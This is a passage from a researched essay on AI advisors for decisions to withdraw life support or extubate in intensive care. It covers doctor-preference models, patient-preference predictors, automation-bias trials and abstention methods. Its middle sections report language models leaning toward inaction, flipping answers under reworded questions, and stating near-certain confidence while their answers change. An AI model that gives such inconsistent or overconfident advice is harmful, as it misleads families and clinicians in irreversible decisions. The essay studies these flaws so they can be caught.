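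The model predicts doctors' choices, so it can be completely accurate and still be wrong for the patient. If most doctors in Amsterdam are too pessimistic about a certain kind of patient, the model will reproduce their pessimism. The form records the expected disability but not how likely it is, so a guess and a near-certainty give the same result. The cases also gave no diagnosis, so the model can't distinguish coma after a cardiac arrest from a head injury.

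Doctors also agreed less than a single percentage might suggest. The published fit implies that the model typically assigned a probability of about 45% to the option a doctor picked, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options. Trainees put significantly more weight on frailty than senior doctors did, but the two hospitals did not clearly differ.

### What "9% would continue" might do to a doctor

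The doctor fills in the twelve factors, and the screen shows the predicted share of colleagues who would make each choice. In Thoral and colleagues' example, only 9% would continue life support. Green marks the factors that favour continuing and red those that favour stopping, with stronger colours for larger effects.

If 9% of doctors would continue life support, some of the other 91% might choose the one-week trial, but a doctor could easily read the figure as "91% would stop". In the second row of the table above, 12% would continue without a limit, but 39% would keep the patient on life support for at least another week. The 9% is also an estimate from the answers of 36 doctors who were asked about invented patients and have not met this one.

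Thoral and colleagues worry that their tool could reinforce majority opinion, and they think that showing a percentage instead of a recommendation partly prevents this. It may help a little, but 9% beside a column of red is close to a recommendation. A doctor who wanted to continue treatment because of something the patient's daughter said that morning might start to doubt herself, even though the form had no place to record what she had learned. If doctors often deferred to the percentage, the next survey would show even fewer who would continue, without any new evidence about patients.

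The researchers have not tested the tool in patient care, so we don't know how strong this effect would be. They cite one study of doctors' networks that suggests colleagues have at least a modest influence on end-of-life treatment.

The figure could also prompt a doctor who has kept a patient on support for weeks out of habit to finally talk to the family. Because the weights are visible, two colleagues who disagree could find out that one of them is mostly reacting to the patient's age, then argue about whether that is right, which would be much harder with a black-box model.

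The tool should show all three percentages and how many doctors they come from, and state plainly that the percentages don't predict recovery. The percentages also don't show what patients want. In similar experiments that Thoral and colleagues cite, members of the public chose withdrawal more often than doctors and nurses did.

### Predicting what the patient would choose

Prince and colleagues report that surrogates misjudge what the patient would have wanted in a third to a half of cases. They also say that surrogates do no better than chance, but for a yes-or-no question that is true only if surrogates are wrong half the time. Doctors are no better placed to judge. For *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation*, Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff at a university hospital, who said they often knew too little about patients' wishes and had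 to decide under time pressure. Many were open to help from AI.

An early proposal was to predict a patient's preferences from facts such as age and sex. These predictions could be right on average, but the sons would learn only what women like their mother tend to want. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a *personalized patient preference predictor*, a language model trained on the patient's own emails, posts, past medical decisions and survey answers. It is still hypothetical. Earp also co-wrote the futility review, which is favourable to the idea.

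The argument for using the predictor is that someone has to guess the patient's wishes anyway. If software predicted those wishes better than relatives do, ignoring it would mean that more patients got treatment they didn't want or went without treatment they did want. Prince and colleagues would use the prediction only after the patient has lost capacity, and as one consideration among several. They also accept that respect for patients may rule out relying on the software if patients would rather have their relatives decide, even knowing that relatives make more mistakes.

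Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, doubt that an AI's guesses about a patient's wishes would be good. Most people have written little about ventilators or dialysis. They leave many posts and purchase records, but it is hard to see how anyone would check what these reveal about their medical wishes.

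Preferences also change. Prince and colleagues cite a review suggesting that only about 70% of patients keep the same wishes about end-of-life care over time. If the other 30% switched between two options, a program that perfectly predicted what patients wanted a few years ago would be right about 70% of them today, only slightly better than the surrogates at their best. Surrogates may also be less accurate than studies suggest, since researchers can check their answers only against patients who can still say what they want.

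Disability makes the problem worse because people often misjudge how they would feel about living with it. Brendel notes that some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury, even severe spinal cord damage, than they had before it. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues imagine someone whose posts repeatedly say she would rather die than live with such an injury. A program that copied her opinions would copy her mistake. If the program wrongly predicts that she would want to continue treatment, she can correct it when she wakes, but she can't correct a wrong prediction that she would refuse. Prince and colleagues accept that wrongly predicting refusal is the worse mistake.

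A prediction might also make things harder for the family. In an example from Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues, the family of a woman on a ventilator thinks dialysis won't benefit her, but the software predicts she would want it. Her children then have to decide whether Facebook posts from three years ago should outweigh what they have seen since. Courts tend to put a patient's presumed wishes above other people's view of her interests, so doctors might feel bound by the prediction even if the software's developers meant it only as an aid.

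In *Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes* (Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues, 2026), the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care, rejects a 2024 proposal by Brender and colleagues "in its current form" but says that its view is provisional. One version of the proposal would have AI search recorded conversations between doctors and patients for end-of-life preferences. The other would have it build a "social portrait" from purchases, social media and other digital traces.

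Some of the committee's reasons concern the recordings. Hospitals can't guarantee that they would stay private, and patients who know that strangers may listen later might speak less openly. A transcript also loses tone of voice, pauses and facial expressions. Software might also discount the one conversation in which a patient made her wishes clear, because it differed from the others. This is a real danger for any system that looks for a typical pattern, since a patient's latest clear statement should usually count for more than ten vague ones before it.

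Furlan and colleagues also fear that doctors who already have too little time and training for these conversations will leave them to the software. Italian law counts time spent communicating with a patient as care. Furlan and colleagues also ask whom to believe when the digital portrait contradicts what the family says.

These objections are convincing against guessing a person's wishes from her shopping, but much weaker against finding what she actually said. If the woman told her family doctor two years ago that she never wanted to depend on others, the doctor's note may be among hundreds of pages that nobody in intensive care has time to read. An AI advisor could find it and show the sons her exact words, the date and what she was talking about. It should also show them any later remark that suggests she felt differently. The sons can then judge whether she meant a stay in a nursing home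 or a month of help after an operation.

### Which way do language models lean?

A general language model will usually give an opinion if asked. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study with 490 participants found the same, and every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing the question could reverse the advice. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both tendencies remained in more realistic dilemmas, where people didn't show them.

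*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) tested this on a larger scale, with 218 scenarios in two versions each. In one scenario, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the model has to say whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to go ahead, and the model has to say whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times is favouring inaction regardless of the outcome, because the deer is left to suffer in the first version and dies in the second.

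| Model family | "No" both times, smaller model | "No" both times, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27% | 17% |

Larger models did better within each family, but a larger model isn't necessarily balanced. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" both times in only 6% of scenarios, but its answers favored acting both times in 23%. GPT-4o-mini answered "no" both times in 45%. The average was about 30% in the scenarios Lee and colleagues selected as likely to expose the bias, and 17% in a random selection. All eight models are older or smaller than today's leading ones, which may do better.

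A preference for inaction can favour either continuing or stopping life support. If the ventilator will keep running unless someone stops it, doing nothing keeps the woman alive. But if her sons and doctors have agreed that a trial of treatment ends today, doing nothing may mean her support stops. Similarly, an AI with a habit of answering "no" would advise continuing if asked "Should we withdraw the ventilator?" and stopping if asked "Should we continue the ventilator?"

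No study seems to have directly compared "withdraw" with "do not continue", but related experiments suggest that such wording could matter. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) describes a test of seven models on high-stakes decisions, with the same odds presented as either a chance of gain or a chance of loss. The change altered the type of recommendation in 22% of cases for the steadiest model and 63% for the least steady. Models seldom switched from advising for something to advising against it, and more often switched between a firm recommendation and none. Such a switch could still affect the woman if "a 4% chance of recovery" led to a cautious summary and "a 96% chance of no recovery" led to firm advice to withdraw.

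The way a person words the question can also change the AI's answer. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that nine open models, tested in medicine and other fields, changed their answers when a question implied a point of view. A tired doctor who types "Is there any point in continuing?" and a son who asks "Is there still hope?" may therefore get different answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can affect a model's answer.

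Wording also affects people's choices. *End-of-Life Preferences* reports a randomised trial in which more people chose life-prolonging care when the researchers described comfort care as refusing treatment. An AI that wrote to the sons about "refusing further treatment" might therefore influence their decision without giving any advice.

It is less clear that models favour treatment itself. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites an earlier finding that models such as ChatGPT and Claude tended to give more care than a situation called for, but its own tests, which included an intensive care dilemma, found no consistent lean. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) put 60 short medical dilemmas to five models. Four of them approved the proposed action in 39 to 44% of answers, while the small Llama-3-8B approved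 it in 17%. On average, pairs of models agreed 79% of the time. The study set no correct answers, so it doesn't show which model was right.

The models' confidence is a bigger concern. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro typically rated its confidence at 0.95 out of 1, although its answer changed in 10% of cases when the researchers repeated the question. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) reports a similar finding by Penn State researchers, who had models choose who should get a donated kidney. People often express indecision in such cases, but the models rarely did.

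A developer can check for these problems by adapting the earlier test, in which the same patient is entered twice. In one version the ventilator will run until someone stops it, and in the other it will stop today unless someone extends its use. The model should favour the same outcome both times. Lee and colleagues found that asking models to consider moral principles before answering made them more consistent, but sometimes also made them more likely to favour acting regardless of the outcome. The developer therefore needs to count both kinds of error.

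### Why a lean towards continuing is also an error

An AI that favours continuing life support whenever it is unsure will give the wrong advice for patients who would refuse it. If 60 of 100 patients would refuse further life support if they could speak, and 40 would want it, an advisor that always recommended continuing would be wrong about 60 of them. One that guessed correctly for 80% of each group would be wrong about only 20. It would recommend continuing for 12 who would refuse and removal for 8 who would want to continue.

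If the two mistakes are equally bad, guessing does a third as much harm as always continuing. If wrongly removing support is nine times as bad as wrongly continuing it, guessing leads to a total harm of 12 + 8 × 9 = 84, compared with 60 for always continuing. So there is a case for continuing for a time while the patient's wishes are unknown. That case depends on a ratio that people can see and argue about, whereas a language model's lean toward continuing is hidden. Like a doctor's own reluctance to stop, this lean can lead to the harm of premature removal being counted twice.

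A lean towards continuing life support is also harder to notice than a lean towards withdrawing it. A patient's death after withdrawal may lead someone to question the decision, but few people will trace a patient's fourth month on a ventilator back to the advice. If the woman's sons ask a language model every week, each answer might be that a few more days would be reasonable. Each could be sensible by itself, but together they could keep her for months in a state she had told her doctor she never wanted. Advice to continue should therefore include a date for the next decision and list what the family and doctors need to find out by then.

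## Do clinicians catch wrong advice to remove support?

An AI advisor leaves the decision to a clinician, so its safety depends partly on whether the clinician notices its mistakes. Intensive care doctors catch most glaringly dangerous advice, but clinicians do much worse when a mistake looks reasonable. There is almost no direct evidence on whether they catch wrong advice to remove life support. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people don't always review AI output well or consistently.

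### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, can lead to two kinds of error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) call it a *commission error* when the user follows a wrong recommendation and an *omission error* when the user misses a problem because the machine gave no warning.

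If the software recommends taking out the breathing tube of the man with pneumonia, and his doctor agrees without checking whether he can cough up phlegm, that could be a commission error. Accepting the comatose woman's 4% without looking at her drug chart could be another, if a sedative is still suppressing her reflexes.

Omission errors can keep a patient on life support too long or end it too early. If staff are used to the software prompting breathing trials and it misses a patient who is ready, they may not test him, and he stays on the ventilator needlessly. If the software normally flags recent sedatives and misses one, doctors may take the missing flag as a sign that the prognosis is reliable and withdraw support too early.

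Lyell and colleagues tested both kinds of error in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students prescribed drugs for nine invented patients, and each patient's list included one dangerous drug. The students had no software in some cases and accurate software alerts in others. In the rest, the software warned against a safe drug and missed the dangerous one.

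| | No software | Accurate alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out the safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could check them against a drug reference in the system. Interruptions and longer cases made no clear difference to how often the students made mistakes.

The second row fairly closely resembles wrong advice against a treatment. But the participants were students, and leaving a drug off a list is a much smaller step than taking a patient off a ventilator.

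### Dangerous doses in a simulated unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic experiment at Imperial College London. In it, 38 intensive care doctors worked one at a time in a simulated unit with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. A screen then showed a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's.

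Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, including one to raise norepinephrine sharply in a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. After seeing the screen, the doctors could change their doses or ask for a senior opinion. They also said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 83% rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for senior help, assuming the senior doctor would have spotted the danger. Junior doctors asked for help more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%), and doctors also asked more often when the advice was unsafe.

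The 83% figure probably overstates how reliably doctors would catch unsafe advice in practice. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues accept could inflate the figure. The doctors had already chosen their own doses, so they could compare the advice with those. They were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so the doctors soon had reason to be wary, whereas a doctor who has seen 300 sensible recommendations in a row may look less closely at the next one.

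The unsafe advice included both overdoses and underdoses, but the results don't separate the two, so we can't tell which the doctors were better at catching.

Each doctor faced two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to talk the doctor out of stopping the advice. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and let the unsafe advice through. Two cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but decisions about life support usually involve a team, and a colleague who agrees with the software could make a doubtful doctor less likely to object.

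The doctors also wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of them. These doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but they didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often to find out what was wrong. An extreme dose looks wrong even without the chart, but a wrong prognosis may look normal until somebody reads there that the patient had a sedative last night and that her kidneys are clearing it slowly.

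### Advice to give less

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers does give some evidence about direction. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 sepsis cases each on a computer. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses that colleagues had chosen, a dose suggested by an AI, or the AI's dose with a list of the facts that had influenced it most.

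The AI's suggestions shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL an hour, compared with the doses of doctors who had no advice. Prescriptions varied more from doctor to doctor when the suggested dose was higher than doctors' usual dose, and less when it was lower. Colleagues' doses had the same effect on this variation.

The result may mean that doctors find it easier to agree on giving less, or it may reflect that doses can't go below zero, which leaves less room to differ at the low end. Either way, it concerns agreement, not accuracy. It helps when more doctors follow correct advice to reduce a drug, but if the advice is wrong, they may agree on a dose that is too low, with fewer dissenting prescriptions to raise suspicion. The experiment also tested adjusting doses, not stopping a treatment altogether.

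Adding an explanation to the AI's dose had little further effect. Doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than the others. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examined the 19 doctors with eye-tracking data from the simulated unit. The screen showed four types of explanation, and the doctors did not pay clearly more attention to any of them when the advice was unsafe. With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a real difference. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a list of reasons beside a recommendation will stop a doctor from following bad advice.

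### Mistakes that look reasonable

Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

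Doctors given error-free suggestions scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors may have been about 28 points. The doctors could ignore the suggestions, but about 70% in both groups used them, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

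Wrong information from any source might have lowered the scores. No group in the trial received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague, so we can't tell from the trial whether doctors trusted the advice because it came from an AI. The harm to a patient would be the same either way, but the remedy might differ. If doctors would believe the same error from anyone, warning them about AI in particular may not help much.

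Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, tested whether the source of a prognosis changes how clinicians respond to it. They asked 283 palliative care clinicians to estimate the chance that each of five patients with advanced cancer would survive two weeks. The clinicians then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers told half of them that the second estimate came from an algorithm and the other half that it came from a clinician in another profession, but both groups saw the same figures.

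On average, the clinicians moved 44% of the way towards the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm and 31% when they thought it came from a person. A clinician who started at 60% and saw an estimate of 90% would therefore end at about 73% if they thought it came from an algorithm and 69% if they thought it came from a person. The difference is modest, but the researchers had told the algorithm group that the tool was only as accurate as a doctor or nurse. Years of experience didn't clearly change the effect.

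This experiment had no planted errors, so it doesn't measure how often clinicians catch them. But judging whether someone will soon die is closer to deciding whether to withdraw life support than choosing a dose is.

A doctor may also revise a prognosis without changing the treatment. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues found that a model's predictions of death made clinicians' own predictions more accurate but did not change their decisions about palliative care referral or planning for future care. A wrong prediction might likewise affect doctors' decisions less than their beliefs. Relying on this would be risky when the decision is whether to withdraw life support, because the expected outcome is often the main reason to withdraw it.

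Qualified staff caught the smallest share of wrong advice in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026). Each of the 59 nurses and nine doctors saw 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, even though on average they trusted them less than the right ones. They rejected 16% of the right ones.

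Most of these participants were nurses judging diagnoses in primary care, so the catch rate may be too low for experienced intensive care doctors. But the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which could have inflated the rate.

### How many errors get through?

Suppose an AI advisor makes 1,000 recommendations to remove support, and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. If clinicians catch 83% of the wrong ones, they will miss 8.5. The table shows the results for the other catch rates.

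| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Wrong removals per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | Festor and colleagues, with requests for senior help | 4 |
| 83% | Festor and colleagues | 8.5 |
| 50% | Choudhury and colleagues | 25 |
| 36% | Lyell and colleagues, false alerts | 32 |

None of these rates comes from decisions about removing life support. They show how much the result depends on a number that nobody has measured for such decisions.

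Clinicians who check the advice also reject some that is correct. If they reject 29% of the 950 correct recommendations, as in the simulated unit, about 276 patients will stay on support that they should have come off. Between six and seven correct removals don't go ahead for every wrong one prevented.

If premature removal is nine times as bad as needless continuation, following every recommendation leads to a total harm of 50 × 9 = 450. With checking, the total is 8.5 × 9 + 275.5 = 352, so checking is worthwhile. If premature removal is only five times as bad, the total is 250 without checking and 318 with it, so checking increases the harm. The totals are equal when premature removal is about 6.6 times as bad.

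This probably overstates the harm from checking. A doctor who rejects advice to extubate may accept it the next morning, and a doctor who rejected a safe dose in the experiment may have preferred another safe dose. Doctors might also reject good advice less often if 5% of recommendations were wrong instead of a third, though they might then catch a smaller share of the errors.

The average catch rate can hide the errors that doctors are most likely to miss. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations have an obvious cause, such as another patient's blood test in the record, and doctors catch 95% of them. The other 20 result from a lingering sedative that doctors tend to overlook too, and they catch only 20%. On average, doctors would miss 17.5 errors, 16 of them involving the sedative. A developer who had tested doctors only with obvious errors would expect them to miss only 2.5 of the 50.

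Clinicians also can't catch some removals that turn out wrong. If doctors extubate 100 patients like the man with pneumonia, about nine of the extubations will fail, and nobody can tell beforehand which nine. Recommending extubation can still be good advice for all 100, so a hospital that counted every failure as a missed error would be blaming its doctors for bad luck.

### Why death gives no feedback

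Doctors can learn from failed extubations. If a software update raised an advisor's failure rate from 5% to 20%, a unit that followed its advice in 50 patients would see about ten failures instead of two or three. Staff would probably notice and start to question the advice.

Clinicians get no such signal after withdrawing support. If a unit withdraws support from 50 patients based on an advisor's prognosis, nearly all will die, whether the advisor was wrong about none of them or ten.

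Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, distinguishes two kinds of self-fulfilling prophecy. In an *operative* one, the patient would have had a poor outcome anyway, and the prediction changed only how it came about. In a *transformative* one, the patient would have recovered, but the prediction led to their death. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards because the prediction comes true in both, so there is "never an error signal".

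The deaths that follow withdrawal can also make the advisor look more accurate. A doctor who has withdrawn support from 50 patients on its advice could sincerely say it has never been wrong, and she may check the next prognosis less carefully. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) argues that ethicists have focused more on the patient who might have lived than on what doctors lose the chance to learn.

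Better feedback might not be enough to correct this. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) analysed the answers of 223 doctors in two online experiments with an invented disease and drug. Each doctor saw 60 patients. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were useless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

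| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating (0–100) | 50 | 0 |
| Doctors' rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Doctors' rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47 |

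In the first experiment, the average doctor withheld a working drug from about 13 of the 30 patients with the "low sensitivity" label. At the recovery rates in the table, six or seven of those patients would have recovered with the drug but did not. The same was true of one or two patients in the "high sensitivity" group. The second group of doctors believed that an ineffective drug worked, even though patients recovered just as often without it.

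A wrong prognosis in intensive care could similarly lead doctors to withhold treatment because they expect it to fail. But the doctors in this study knew only the label and the result for each patient. Vinas and colleagues accept that relying on the AI may have been a sensible response to an unfamiliar disease, especially since doctors normally have good reason to follow established systems. The doctors also weren't told whether anyone had validated the AI, and many may have assumed that someone had.

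Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they also learned after every case whether the advice had been right and won or lost points accordingly.

A hospital could at least test its doctors' withdrawal decisions on past cases with known outcomes. It could take the records of patients who stayed on support, some who recovered and some who didn't, and attach a falsely pessimistic prognosis to some of those who recovered. Doctors would decide what they would have recommended and then learn what happened. This wouldn't reveal mistakes about patients who have already died, but the hospital could measure how often its doctors catch a wrong prognosis.

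### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether clinicians respond differently to wrong advice to stop life support and wrong advice to start it. The student study comes close, but its alerts always warned against a drug and its missing alerts always left a drug unflagged, so it can't separate the effect of the advice's direction from the effect of receiving a warning or not.

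Clinicians could plausibly be more or less likely to catch mistakes when the advice is to remove life support. Doctors who are reluctant to stop treatment might look harder for mistakes in that advice and catch more of them, though they would probably also reject more good advice. But when a patient looks very ill and the team already expects her to die, a wrong prognosis may only confirm what everyone thinks.

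A trial could settle this by giving different doctors opposite wrong advice about the same patient. For a patient who needs a moderate dose of norepinephrine, some doctors would see advice to stop the drug now and others advice to double the dose. A panel of specialists would first have to judge the two mistakes equally dangerous, because otherwise the trial would partly measure how obvious each one was. The wrong advice should include subtle mistakes as well as glaring ones.

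Liberation and withdrawal need separate sets of cases. For liberation, the researchers could compare wrong advice to extubate with wrong advice to intubate. For withdrawal, they could use patients who stayed on support and whose outcomes are known. Some doctors would see a falsely hopeless prognosis for a patient who recovered, and others would see a falsely hopeful one for a patient who did not recover.

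One group of doctors should get no advice, to show how often doctors make the same mistakes on their own. Another should use software that normally gives warnings but misses some problems. Doctors should accept advice through the same action, such as signing an order, whether the advice is to remove support or to continue it. In the simulated unit, the main question was whether doctors would step in to stop a machine, but a real advisor does nothing until someone agrees.

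The trial would need about 265 wrong recommendations in each direction to distinguish a catch rate of 83% from one of 73%. Festor and colleagues had 76 in total. If each doctor saw two wrong recommendations in each direction, the trial would need at least 133 doctors, and somewhat more because answers from the same doctor tend to be alike. If each doctor saw 40 cases, the four wrong recommendations would make up only 10% of the advice, which is closer to real use than a third or a half. Doctors in the 2023 computer experiment took about 80 seconds per case, so 40 cases would take just under an hour at that pace.

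The researchers should report how often doctors reject good advice as well as how often they catch bad advice. A doctor who refused every recommendation to remove support would catch all the bad advice, but would also keep patients on the ventilator when the advice to remove it was right.

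## When should the AI give no recommendation?

Clinicians overlook many of an AI advisor's plausible mistakes, so the advisor can also prevent harm by withholding the recommendations it is most likely to get wrong. In *abstention*, the advisor makes no recommendation and explains why. It should abstain when its best recommendation would probably do more harm than leaving the decision to the clinician, or when something about the patient or the data makes its probability estimate unreliable. In either case, it can usually still give the clinician something useful.

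### Chow's rule

In 1970, Chow worked out when software that sorts cases should decline to sort one. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two outcomes when both errors are equally bad. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for passing the case on, the software should answer only when one outcome has a probability above 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, it should answer only when one outcome is more than 80% likely.

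With life support, the two errors are rarely equal. In the earlier notation, recommending removal has an expected loss of d × L, and recommending continuation has one of (1 − d) × H. The advisor should abstain when both are greater than c, which happens when

c / L < d < 1 − c / H

If L is 9, H is 1 and c is 0.6, the advisor recommends removal when d is below 6.7% and continuation when d is above 40%. In between, it abstains. The man with pneumonia is in that range at 9%. With high-flow oxygen his risk falls to about 6%, and the advisor can recommend taking the tube out. (This leaves out the cost of moving the tube.)

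The harder an error is to undo, the larger L becomes.

| L, with H = 1 and c = 0.6 | Recommend removal | Abstain | Recommend continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | d below 30% | 30–40% | d above 40% |
| 9 | d below 6.7% | 6.7–40% | d above 40% |
| 49 | d below 1.2% | 1.2–40% | d above 40% |
| 99 | d below 0.6% | 0.6–40% | d above 40% |

The range widens only at the lower end. The top row might suit stopping a blood-pressure drug that staff can restart within minutes, and the bottom rows might suit a withdrawal that ends in death. For the woman in a coma, whose d is 4%, the advisor would recommend removal if L is 9 and abstain if L is 49.

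The table keeps c fixed, but c includes the mistakes clinicians make on cases the advisor passes to them. If they wrongly remove support from 1 in 100 of these patients, that adds 0.09 to c when L is 9 and 0.49 when L is 49. If L rose from 9 to 49 and nothing else changed, c would therefore rise from 0.6 to 1.0. The advisor would then never abstain, because its best recommendation never has an expected loss above 0.98 when L is 49. Abstaining is safer only if the clinician does better than the advisor would have done.

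The penalty c for giving no recommendation can also differ between patients, or between noon and the end of a night shift. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) therefore gives each case its own c. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out a harder problem, which is that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, and in practice they never are.

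### What the probability leaves out

A model can assign high confidence to a recommendation even when it has no relevant information about the patient. In an interview with Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Maximin Lange of King's College London describes language models that gave such patients the same confidence score as a textbook case. Chow's rule would allow those recommendations because it withholds a recommendation only when confidence is low.

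Five conditions should therefore block a recommendation to remove support, whatever the probability.

| Condition | Example | What the software can check |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is unlike the training data | A man on long-term dialysis gets a score meant for acute kidney injury | How closely his record resembles those in the training data |
| Inputs are missing or out of date | The last oxygen reading came before a change of ventilator settings | The time of each measurement, and what has changed since |
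| Sedation may hide the brain's state | Reflexes are absent the morning after a sedative infusion | The drug chart, and how well the kidneys and liver clear the drug |
| Models disagree | One gives a 3% chance of recovery and another 20% | Whether the estimates lead to different advice |
| Withdrawal shaped the recorded outcomes | Nearly all similar patients died after their support stopped | How many similar patients stayed on support |

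Each condition should block only the advice it undermines. A lingering sedative makes a prognosis for the brain unreliable, but it's no reason to withhold advice about lowering norepinephrine. If two models give 1% and 3% and both are below the threshold, their disagreement doesn't matter. Models trained on the same withdrawals can share a mistake, so their agreement may be weak evidence.

### Conformal prediction

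*Conformal prediction* turns a model's probability into a list of outcomes that the model can't rule out. For a 10% error rate, it works like this:

1. The developer trains a model and sets aside 99 other patients with known outcomes.
2. Each of the 99 gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A patient who died after the model put death at 80% scores 0.2.
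3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. (With n patients and an error rate of α, it is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
4. For a new patient, the software works out the score that each possible outcome would have, and lists every outcome at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, the list includes every outcome with a probability of at least 30%. For a patient with a 10% chance of death, it includes only "survival", and for one with a 45% chance, it includes both outcomes. The software can treat a list of both as an abstention, as *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) does for deaths from sepsis. The list can be empty if the cut-off is low.

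The method guarantees that the list will include the true outcome at least 90% of the time. If the new patient and the other 99 all come from the same population, the new patient's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which lists both outcomes more often.

But the 90% is an average, and the lists can include the true outcome far less often for some groups. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in hospital from the first-day intensive care records of 106,488 patients at 82 American hospitals. With one model, the lists included the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, but for only 16.1% of those who died. If 100 of 1,000 patients died, the lists would include the true outcome for about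 879 of the 900 survivors and 16 of the 100 who died.

You et al. corrected this by setting separate cut-offs for each outcome and risk group. The lists then included death for 90.8% of the patients who died, but they contained both outcomes for 63.7% of all patients. Outside intensive care, *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reports a similar result, with coverage near 90% and both outcomes listed in 72.7% of predictions.

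Averaging over hospitals can also hide errors. If the lists are right for 80% of patients in one hospital and 100% in another of the same size, the average is 90%. You et al. tried separate cut-offs for patients with and without a particular measurement. This improved coverage in the combined data, but much of the gain disappeared when they looked at each hospital separately.

Conformal prediction's guarantee covers the recorded outcome, which may be a death that followed withdrawal of life support. A list containing only "death" could be right 90% of the time because doctors stopped treatment, and the method can't show what would have happened if they had continued.

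### Learning to defer

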